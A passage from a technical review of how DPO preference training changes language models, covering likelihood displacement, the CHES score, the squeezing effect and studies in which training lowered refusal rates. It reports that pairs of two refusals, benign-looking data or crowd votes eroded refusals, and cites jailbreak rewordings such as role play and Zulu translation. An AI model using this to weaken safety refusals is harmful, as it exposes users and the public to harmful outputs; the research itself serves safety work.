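The proof treats $h$ as if training could move it freely, but in a real model $h$ depends on weights that all prompts share. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a small experiment on the same problem that looks at whole answers. One training step on a pair made the chosen answer and lightly edited versions of it more likely, while the likelihood of unrelated answers barely changed. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests it as a cause of displacement. If the rejected answer is a near-copy of the chosen one, pushing down the rejected answer would presumably push down the chosen one too.

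### The CHES score

In longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues reduce them to one number per pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

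A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's likelihood. In the exact theorem, each combination of positions has its own coefficient. The score sets all these coefficients to one because most of them (over 69% on average) are positive.

That shortcut is crude, so the researchers tested it. They ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order matched perfectly. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two other measures of similarity didn't predict the fall: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and a comparison of only the last hidden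 embeddings. A deployer therefore can't find the risky pairs by looking for shared wording.

One of the highest-scoring pairs contains two sound tutorials on braiding hair. The chosen one is 268 tokens long and the rejected one is 564. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer is a full recipe for crab bisque and the rejected answer is little more than a title.

### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

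Razin and colleagues then tried to make two finished assistants, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that an assistant should decline, and used 85% of them for training. Each assistant wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a harmful answer. If both answers were refusals or both were harmful, a separate reward model picked the better one. The researchers call these pairs on-policy because each assistant trained on its own answers, but the answers were written before training began, so the training was offline in this report's terms.

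The assistants already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. One pass of DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No pair favoured a harmful answer over a refusal, and the training included nothing meant to keep the assistants helpful. After training on such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, a request it had previously answered with two polite refusals that differed mainly in wording.

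The researchers trained the assistants on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two harmful answers. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had with the full dataset.

Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that kept the loss falling, 0.000005, which is ten times the rate that Wang and colleagues found to be most common for DPO. A lower rate might have done less harm. The models were also small, and the training set held only about 370 prompts. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always has this effect.

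### Three remedies

The same experiment compared three ways of preventing the fall.

| Training | Change in the chosen answers' log probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Same, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
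| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The SFT term, an anchor like the one in ORPO, kept the chosen answers likely and prevented the drop in refusals. The researchers had tuned its weight for the highest refusal rate. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a later study of a DPO variant with such a term, the reward for chosen answers (their scaled gain in log probability) stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, but the term did not stop the reward for rejected answers from falling to −14.2.

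Each human-labelled pair contained a refusal and a harmful reply. The answers came from a range of other models. Training made the refusals more likely, but the researchers used a learning rate five times lower for this data, which may explain part of the improvement.

The filtered dataset kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. This removed most pairs whose two answers were of the same type. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Filtering also meant much less training, but that alone would have left the refusal rate near its starting point, and the rate rose.

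The filtered run also shows that chosen answers can become less likely without refusals becoming rarer. The chosen answers' log-probability fell by 28 to 46 nats, yet the assistants refused more often. When the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful reply, they differ partly in whether they refuse, so the lost probability can presumably move to other refusals.

Filtering at this level discards at least 85% of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that similar pairs may still be useful even if a margin-based loss handles them badly, which is a reason to change the method before discarding the pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also focuses on the loss, examining the conditions under which a DPO-like method stays stable.

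### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces the fall in the preferred answer's probability to how DPO pushes down the rejected answer. When training lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its own current probability. The most likely of these other tokens gains the most, and the rest can lose probability to it even though their scores have risen.

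Suppose that after writing "but please" in the hedged warranty answer, the model gives 80% to "note", 19% to "see" and 1% to "check", and the rejected answer continues with "check". A strong push against "check" lowers it almost to zero, but also raises "note" to 93% and cuts "see" to 7%. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely. If "check" had started at 70%, with "note" at 24% and "see" at 6%, an equally strong push would have raised both alternatives.

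They tested the idea on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 5,000 preference pairs, tracking several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, and rewordings of the chosen answer lost probability faster than the chosen answer itself. Probability shifted to the token the model already ranked first at each position. The summed log probability of those top-ranked tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger increase than SFT produced for its own training answers (−130 to −90). The chosen answer's decline was worse when a longer round of SFT came before DPO, which matters for deployers because OpenAI and Google Cloud both recommend SFT first.

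Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run that SFT on both answers of each pair, so that the rejected answer is no longer improbable when DPO starts to lower its probability. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as a judge preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. These comparisons did not measure refusals. If a deployer's rejected answers are harmful replies, this method would train the assistant to write them before DPO trains it not to.

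Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole cause. They prove that in the simple case Ren and Sutherland analyse, with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding $h$, the chosen answer never loses probability. The push towards it more than offsets the squeeze, so any displacement has to come from changes in $h$. Their refusal experiment also suggests that squeezing isn't the whole cause. The assistants had written the rejected answers themselves, so those answers were probably not rare. The most likely response to most of the prompts was a refusal, so squeezing alone would seem to predict more refusals.

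Ren and Sutherland regard the two analyses as compatible, and add that the effect is more complicated in long answers when both pushes act. The two analyses fit together in one respect. At the first token where the answers differ, the push towards the chosen answer offsets the squeeze. After that token, the answers have different contexts, and no matching push acts at the same position.

More recent work mostly refines the squeezing account. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected answers is a normal part of learning from preferences and does harm only once an answer has become extremely unlikely, so its method weakens the push only for those answers. The paper also reproduces the effect in a simple classifier, without a language model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and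 displacement as the same effect and attributes it to errors that grow quickly along sharply curved directions of the loss.

### Displacement without a loss of refusals

With other data, DPO has lowered the probability of chosen answers and still made models safer. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied SFT on general instructions to base models from eight families, then trained them on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. DPO clearly lowered the likelihood of the chosen answers in Gemma-2, the one model whose probabilities they plotted. Across the eight models, DPO still brought the attack success rate well below that of SFT alone, but it also increased over-refusal and made answers worse in general.

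The paper's method, Suan, adds a penalty whenever either answer's probability drifts from its value under the reference model. DPO's loss has no such penalty. Suan prevented the fall in the preferred answer's probability and came close to DPO's safety with less over-refusal. It also weights pairs differently from DPO, so the comparison doesn't prove that displacement caused the over-refusal. Raising beta in DPO did not replace the penalty, because it did not reliably keep the model closer to the reference.

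Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, started from finished assistants, as a deployer would. They used 20,000 pairs, half of them with harmful prompts, each with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. On StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests, DPO raised the share of safe responses from 80.5% to 84.0% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from 67.5% to 78.9% for Vicuna-7B and from 47.1% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But against GCG, an automated attack that adds adversarial text to the end of a request, Mistral's share of safe responses fell from 77.0% to 65.3%.

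Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to a different property of the pairs, an imbalance in how well the model understands the two answers. They estimate this from how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each answer, and split the data in half by the size of the imbalance. Mistral trained on the more balanced half had safety scores 1.3 points higher on StrongREJECT and 4 points higher on XSTest, although the margin grew less during training. Choosing balanced pairs is compatible with choosing distinct ones, since a refusal and a harmful reply can differ completely in content and still be equally predictable to the model.

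### Pairs that differ only in tone or length

The two answers in a deployer's preference pair are often similar, more like two refusals than a refusal and a harmful reply. For example, both may give a customer the same facts about a pair of boots, but the chosen one is warmer or shorter. By the reasoning behind the CHES score, DPO could easily make the chosen answers in such pairs less likely. This is an inference, because none of these experiments trained an assistant on brand-voice pairs or on pairs built to favour brevity.

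Brevity data also resembles the risky pairs in the relative lengths of its answers. Razin and colleagues note that the rejected answer is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, while the chosen answer tends to be longer in low-scoring pairs. This is because hidden embeddings mostly point in broadly the same direction, so the sums in the score grow with length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between the two answers' embeddings are positive. In the warranty example, the chosen answer has eight tokens and the rejected one has 18. If every dot product were exactly 1, the score would be $8 \times 18 - 8 \times 8 = 80$. With the labels swapped, it would be $18 \times 8 - 18 \times 18 = -180$.

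The length-adjusted score, which the researchers used to filter the refusal data, would be zero either way. Because it deliberately removes length, a deployer can't use it to determine whether a longer rejected answer causes displacement or merely tends to accompany it. Computing either version takes one run of the model over the dataset, but it requires access to the hidden embeddings, which is simple with an open-weight model and generally impossible through a hosted service.

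If the chosen warranty answer loses probability, that probability may go to a harmless answer like "Yes, it does." Razin and colleagues say it is hard to predict in general which answers will gain, and they take DPO's success in ordinary instruction training as a sign that displacement there is often benign.

Refusals are probably more exposed. Suppose the shop applies its style guide to them too, with "Sorry, we can't help with that one!" as the chosen answer and "I'm unable to assist with that request" as the rejected one. The shop may add such pairs to keep refusals in the training data. But both answers refuse, as in most of the SORRY-Bench pairs, so the refusal cancels out of the difference between them. If the rejected answer were a harmful reply instead, the difference would include the refusal, although a host's screening might block the file. SFT on the shop's own refusals avoids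 this cancellation because it raises their probability directly.

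## Preference for helpful answers and the loss of refusals

Every preference pair in the SORRY-Bench experiment began with a harmful request, whereas most deployers' pairs begin with ordinary questions. Training on those pairs can also make an assistant refuse less, even when no prompt or answer in the training data is harmful.

### How refusals collect among the rejected answers

People who ask a question usually want an answer, so a reply that answers tends to be preferred over one that declines. After a few hundred such choices, each of them sensible, nearly all the refusals in a deployer's preference data are on the rejected side. As in the security-tag example, DPO then lowers the probability of words that the assistant also needs for refusing harmful requests.

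The model can learn to help immediately even from pairs that contain no outright refusals, if the chosen answers begin with the requested help and the rejected ones begin by discussing whether to give it.

Some raters also vote against correct refusals. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven public feedback datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where visitors compare replies from two models, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs that showed this difference most strongly, the refusal was a correct response to a toxic request, and the winning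 reply was often unsafe.

Some raters penalize answers that engage with harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, whose raters judged harmlessness as well as helpfulness, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Using different methods, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that general arena votes gave roughly no encouragement to less harmful answers, while the other preference datasets it compared encouraged them.

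How a model refuses also affects how people judge the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 participants to evaluate 3,840 query-response pairs. Replies that gave general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the user's actual motive made almost no difference. A curt refusal is therefore likely to lose a preference comparison whoever is asking, while one that offers something useful is more likely to be chosen.

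Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users do, but not technical refusals such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data." So if the labels drive the loss of refusals, training on pairs labelled by an AI should remove fewer ethical refusals than training on pairs labelled by the public.

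### Public votes and AI labels on the same model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to TÜLU 2 13B, an open model that had received only SFT, in separate runs on 14 preference datasets. Their safety score averages XSTest and ToxiGen, a test for toxic text about groups of people. The model scored 91.8 before DPO.

Training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 lowered the score to 67.3, and a larger set from 2024 lowered it to 58.1. Every other dataset left it between 89.5 and 93.1. UltraFeedback, which is labeled by AI, kept it at about 92, and HH-RLHF raised it slightly. Ivison and colleagues suggested that the Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies, and a later analysis by Movva and colleagues supports this.

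Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the Arena data. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 pairs in which an unsafe reply had beaten a refusal, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss on other subjects. They didn't train an assistant on the corrected pairs, but DPO learns from the same labels as a reward model, so it would presumably benefit too.

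The training method also made a difference. Ivison and colleagues used the 2023 votes for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method that uses a reward model. PPO lowered the safety score to 79.4, a drop about half as large as under DPO, so on-policy training reduced the effect of the labels but didn't eliminate it. They didn't run SFT on the chosen Arena answers, which would have shown whether the rejected refusals or the chosen unsafe answers did more harm.

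### Refusals lost while training on UltraFeedback

Training on UltraFeedback did no visible harm to TÜLU 2, but it removed more than a third of a smaller model's refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). The paper examines whether the last text a model sees in pretraining affects how well its refusals survive later training.

The experiment started from OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. Six copies, or branches, each trained on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, differently filtered web pages, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

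Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 conversations, some of which taught it to refuse. Each branch next went through the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with a beta of 0.1 and the usual learning rate of 0.0000005. The researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

They measured refusals before and after DPO on harmful requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest. The XSTest requests are handwritten and resemble harmless ones. For example, "How do I commit fraud?" has the harmless counterpart "What is fraud?" After SFT, the web branch refused an average of 89.5% of requests across the three sets, and the safety branch refused 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell during DPO. The first column shows another control, which went straight from the early checkpoint to SFT without the extra 500 million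 tokens.

| Harmful requests | No extra text, UltraFeedback | Web text, UltraFeedback | Safety text, UltraFeedback | Web text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 15.5 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 9.1 |

After DPO, the web branch refused only about 57% of harmful requests, yet the researchers could measure very little that it had learned from the training. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened slightly, but the model still ranked the chosen answer higher only 49.3% of the time.

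The losses differ greatly between the three sets, perhaps because the model favors refusal more strongly on some prompts than on others. The researchers had the model take the most likely token at each step, so it refuses whenever the opening of a refusal scores higher than the opening of an answer. Suppose the refusal leads by 6 nats on a request for bomb instructions and by 1 nat on "How do I get into a locked car?" If DPO cuts the lead by 2 nats on every prompt, the model still refuses the first request but now answers the second. Its refusal rate would barely change on a test full of blatant requests but would fall sharply on requests it only narrowly refused before. A deployer who checks a tuned model only with blatant requests could therefore miss most of the loss.

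Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", near the beginning. With this method, a change of wording could be mistaken for a change of behaviour, so they checked it against WildGuard, a classifier that goes by the meaning of the reply. The two agreed on 97% to 99% of replies. However, a reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, especially when it comes from a very small model. WildGuard's harm ratings differed at most weakly between the web and safety branches, despite the gap in refusals.

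### The last pretraining text and the amount of pretraining

The safety branch lost about 8 points less than the web branch, although it started no higher. DPO changed the weights of both by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller update doesn't explain the difference. The order of the training text also mattered. A branch trained on filtered web pages and then safety text lost 34.8 points on XSTest after DPO, while one trained on the same texts in the opposite order lost 50.7. Pythia-1B, a second small model, lost an average of 25.3 points from DPO after training on web text and 10.5 after training on safety text.

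This protection made the OLMo branch more likely to refuse in general. After DPO, it declined more of the harmless or borderline prompts in OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal, than the web branch did. Text about norms and values contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

A deployer can't choose what text a model was trained on last in pretraining, and may not be able to find out. The result from a later OLMo checkpoint, after about four trillion tokens, is more useful for finished assistants. At that checkpoint, the same 500 million tokens of safety text made almost no difference. After DPO, the web branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests, 70.9% of BeaverTails and 84.7% of XSTest, an average of about 85%. Its average refusal rate can therefore have fallen by at most 15 points, less than half the early checkpoint's loss. Large losses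 in a barely pretrained model thus don't reliably predict how much a commercial assistant would lose.

### Learning rate, votes and arithmetic

Lowering the DPO learning rate to 0.0000002 reduced the loss of refusals in both the web and safety branches and preserved the difference between them. It presumably also slowed the intended learning from the preference pairs.

With Chatbot Arena votes in place of UltraFeedback, the web branch lost only 9.1 points and the safety branch 6.8. In the TÜLU experiments, by contrast, the Arena votes caused losses and UltraFeedback caused none. But the Arena run here was much shorter, with about 20,000 comparisons and 160 training steps, against 469 steps for UltraFeedback. Per hundred steps, the web branch lost about 6 points with Arena votes and 7 with UltraFeedback. This comparison is rough because the loss probably doesn't grow evenly, but it gives no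 sign that AI-made labels caused smaller losses in this model.

The reinforcement learning runs suggest why. Lu and colleagues trained the same SFT models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using an on-policy method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and rewarding correct answers. The training contained no preference pairs and nothing about refusing. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both branches, while refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Training on a second arithmetic game lowered refusals by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

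GRPO penalized distance from the SFT model only on the arithmetic prompts. Many of the refusals that the UltraFeedback runs removed may therefore be ones that this small model would lose under almost any further training.

TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on the fully pretrained Llama 2, was more robust and kept its safety score after training on twelve of the fourteen datasets. For a model like that, ordinary further training seems to reduce safety only slightly, while labels that reward unsafe answers seem to reduce it a great deal. The scores may hide smaller losses, however, because XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses fewer of both could offset its losses on the harmful requests with gains on the harmless ones.

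Lu and colleagues also looked for changes in character, using questionnaires on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), persona and values. The ranking of the branches on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, and the persona results pointed in no consistent direction, so the researchers treat both as null. The questionnaires compared the branches only with one another, so they do not show whether DPO changed the persona of all the branches in the same way.

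The loss of refusals can't be attributed to DPO itself, because no branch continued SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. The DPO training combined extra steps, helpful answers and a push against the rejected ones. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues) found that harmless-looking preference data can weaken refusals more than comparable SFT.

### Preference pairs as a remedy for over-refusal

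A deployer may want fewer refusals. An outdoor shop, for example, has little use for an assistant that won't discuss camping knives. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) used DPO in *POROver* to reduce over-refusal while keeping the assistant safe. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on 20,000 general instructions and 20,000 harmful ones with safe replies. The resulting model was very safe but answered only 57.6% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, such as a question about unsafe ways to dispose of household chemicals.

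The DPO data had two parts. For harmless prompts that the model had wrongly declined, the researchers used a helpful GPT-4o answer as the chosen answer and the model's own refusal as the rejected one. For each harmful prompt, they scored eight GPT-4o replies with a safety classifier and used the safest as the chosen answer. They kept a harmful prompt only if the scores of its safest and least safe replies were far enough apart.

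After DPO, the model answered 82.1% of the harmless prompts, about 320 more of the 1,319 than before. The classifier judged 97.9% of its replies to harmful OR-Bench prompts safe, down from 98.6%, which is about 14 unsafe replies to 655 prompts instead of 9. Phi-3-7B improved by a similar amount, answering 85.0% of the harmless prompts, up from 54.8%, while its share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 98.5% to 97.9%. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak was also maintained.

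Checkpoint selection helped POROver keep its refusals when the OLMo branches lost theirs. Karaman and colleagues tested safety and over-refusal on validation prompts at every step and kept the best version, while the OLMo branches were trained to the end of a fixed recipe. The learning rate and beta don't explain the difference. Karaman and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high as Lu and colleagues did, and a beta of 0.025 instead of 0.1, which lets each preference pair change the model more.

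When Karaman and colleagues left harmful prompts out of the DPO data, safety declined significantly and the model became barely more useful. They suspect that without such examples, the model learns to comply with everything. They did not try SFT on the same prompts and chosen answers, which might have fixed the over-refusal without DPO.

### False refusals in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop in over-refusal in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained as an assistant, on 3,000 harmful prompts translated into Hausa from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset and corrected by hand. After SFT on the chosen refusals, the model declined 40.5% of harmless requests. DPO on the preference pairs reduced this to 11.0%, and the study reports that the model still refused all 500 harmful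 test prompts.

In these pairs, the chosen answers were refusals and the rejected ones complied with harmful requests, so training on them would more likely increase refusals than reduce them. The researchers argue that the contrast taught the model when to refuse, but it is simpler to compare the model with the untuned assistant.

| Measure | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
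| Harmful requests counted as refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (0 to 1) | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| Language quality of replies to harmful requests (0 to 1) | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.023 |

The DPO model scores almost the same as the untuned assistant on every measure. Their published answers are also similar. For example, both drift into Chinese when asked what a Hausa dish called *dahu* is. DPO may have undone the earlier SFT, or the SFT weights may not have carried over into the DPO run. Either would explain why false refusals fell, even if the model had not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

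The perfect refusal rate can't show whether DPO weakened refusals, because even garbled text passes the test. The untuned assistant already had a perfect rate because its Hausa was too weak to produce anything harmful, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out. When a test prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the DPO model rambled about the shop's history and never declined, yet it had a perfect refusal rate under the AI judge's labels.

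The helpfulness score gives one point for a helpful reply and half a point for a partly helpful one, so a score of 0.255 means that at least 49% of the harmless requests got no useful answer. The refusal rate on these requests was only 11.0%, so most of these failures weren't counted as refusals. The study is therefore weak evidence that DPO fixes over-refusal, and it doesn't test what preference pairs favouring compliance would do.

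Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations cut SFT's false refusals to 24.5% but left DPO's at 11.0%. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that these extra pairs often contained two safe answers of different quality, which gave DPO little to learn from. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate. Lemofouet and colleagues could not have detected a similar drop, because their measured refusal rate stayed at 100% whatever the model wrote.

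### Which prompts carry the refusals

POROver differs from the OLMo experiments, where refusals eroded, partly in how its preference data labels refusals. Refusals are the rejected answers on harmless prompts, but the chosen answers on harmful prompts mostly decline. The wording of a refusal therefore no longer predicts the label by itself, so the model has to take the request into account.

Suppose, for example, that each pair changes a refusal's lead by 1 unit on prompts like its own and by 0.6 units on prompts of the other kind, because refusals share much of their wording. A pair with a harmless prompt and a rejected refusal lowers the lead by 1 on harmless prompts and by 0.6 on harmful ones. A pair with a harmful prompt and a chosen refusal raises it by 1 on harmful prompts and by 0.6 on harmless ones. Together, the two pairs lower the lead by 0.4 on harmless prompts and raise it by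 0.4 on harmful ones.

With three harmful prompts for every harmless one, the lead on harmless prompts rises by 0.8 and over-refusal gets worse. Similarly, Karaman and colleagues found that at the loosest threshold they tried, which let in the most harmful prompts, the model stayed very safe but remained reluctant to answer harmless questions.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects how much DPO reduces over-refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety* (2025) compared DPO on harmless prompts that a model represents as close to the boundary between safe and unsafe with DPO on prompts drawn at random from the same pool. The near-boundary prompts reduced over-refusal more in both models tested. They presumably also have the most influence on how a model responds to harmful requests just across the boundary, so a deployer most needs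 to include examples of those requests in which refusal is the chosen response.

In an ordinary export of customer chats, most refusals are responses to harmless questions, and customers rightly disliked them. Customers may also have given a thumbs-down to the few refusals of harmful requests, which would leave hardly any refusals as chosen responses. If the shop filters out every harmful prompt before training, it removes these wrongly labelled refusals but also loses the chance to correct their labels and use them as counterexamples.

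## DPO and supervised fine-tuning compared on matched data

The OLMo experiments did not include an SFT run on UltraFeedback to compare with DPO, but a few other studies have run both methods from the same starting model. Of these, *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares the most training objectives and is the most relevant to persona.

### Six objectives and a rising token budget

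The six objectives were SFT, DPO, ORPO and three variants of SFT. KL-regularised tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour in front of each prompt, so that the model ties its behaviour to the marker. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when told to.

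The researchers trained five finished assistants with two to nine billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used LoRA, a common kind of adapter, with the same learning rate for every objective. The training data were ordinary tasks: school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. If a mathematics problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, that is roughly 125 to 4,000 examples.

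They then sent each model harmful requests from StrongREJECT, reworded in five ways that often get past refusals, such as role play or translation into Zulu. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answers.

With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives hardly differed, and the results depended mostly on the starting model. Differences between the objectives began to appear at 100,000 tokens and were clearer by 400,000. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on mathematics, became vulnerable fastest under SFT and DPO when the attack told it to play a character without rules. ORPO had the lowest attack success rate at large token counts.

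A team with 500 preference pairs of 200 tokens each would train on 100,000 tokens in one pass. These results suggest that the choice between DPO and supervised fine-tuning would affect refusals only slightly after one pass, and more after several.

### The averages behind the ranking

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO leave models more vulnerable than the other objectives across all four tasks. Their averages for Llama-3.1-8B over all attacks and budgets don't support that ranking well.

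| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised tuning | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

On engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, the six objectives lie within 1.6 points of each other, and each figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. DPO did slightly worse than SFT on mathematics, slightly better on engineering and cybersecurity, and the same on legal reasoning. Nothing in the table suggests that either method is safer.

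The methods do differ in the mathematics column, but not all of the differences fit the paper's account. ORPO has the lowest average and SFT the second lowest, and their intervals barely overlap (5.8% to 7.8% for ORPO, 7.3% to 9.7% for SFT). KL-regularised tuning, which the paper recommends for limiting vulnerability, has the highest average, and its interval lies entirely above SFT's.

Averaging over budgets could hide a gap that opens only late in training, since all objectives give similar results at small budgets, which brings the averages closer together. That may well have happened with SFT and ORPO, but it can't explain the result for KL-regularised tuning. If that objective matched SFT at small budgets and rose more slowly afterwards, its average would be lower than SFT's, but it is three points higher. Perhaps KL-regularised tuning resisted the rule-free character well and some of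 the other attacks badly.

The ORPO model also learned less mathematics. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, it had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% for inoculation prompting. It may have kept more of its refusals partly because it had learned less. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that a combined objective is harder to optimise, but the preference term had a weight of only 0.05, below the range that Hong and colleagues used with larger models. A model trained on an objective so close to plain SFT shouldn't learn mathematics much more slowly than one trained with SFT, so another difference between the runs may be involved.

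### Unsafe rejected answers and a missing reference model

The training data also wasn't quite the same across objectives. SFT trained on correct answers to the tasks, while for DPO and ORPO the researchers deliberately included unsafe responses among the rejected answers. Even with these examples of what to avoid, DPO's attack success rate was no better overall than SFT's. A deployer's pairs about boots and warranties would contain no such examples, so the study may overstate how well DPO would perform in that use.

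Another complication is that the DPO loss printed in the paper has no reference model. It subtracts the log probability of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one and multiplies the difference by beta. Suppose a correct solution to a mathematics problem has a log probability of −30 nats and an unsafe answer to the same problem has −130. With beta at 0.1, the printed loss gives this pair a margin of 10 before training starts, and so a weight of about 0.00005. Under standard DPO, the weight would start at 0.5. Under the printed formula, the unsafe answers would have had almost no effect on training, because the model was already very unlikely to give them.

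The formula may be a simplification, as standard DPO software includes the reference model by default. The printed loss for KL-regularised tuning also looks like a mistake, since it subtracts the penalty and would reward the model for moving away from the reference. But the paper's list of settings gives no beta for DPO, so it is hard to tell how strongly either version of the loss would have trained the model.

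Using the same learning rate for both methods doesn't make the comparison fair either. The researchers used 0.00002 throughout, which is the usual rate for SFT but forty times the usual rate for DPO, although adapters generally tolerate higher rates than full training. If the token budget counted both answers in each pair, DPO also used fewer prompts than SFT at the same budget.

### Dark Triad questions and TruthfulQA

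Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for changes in persona using questionnaires on the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They measured the probability the model gave to the answer that a person with the trait would choose.

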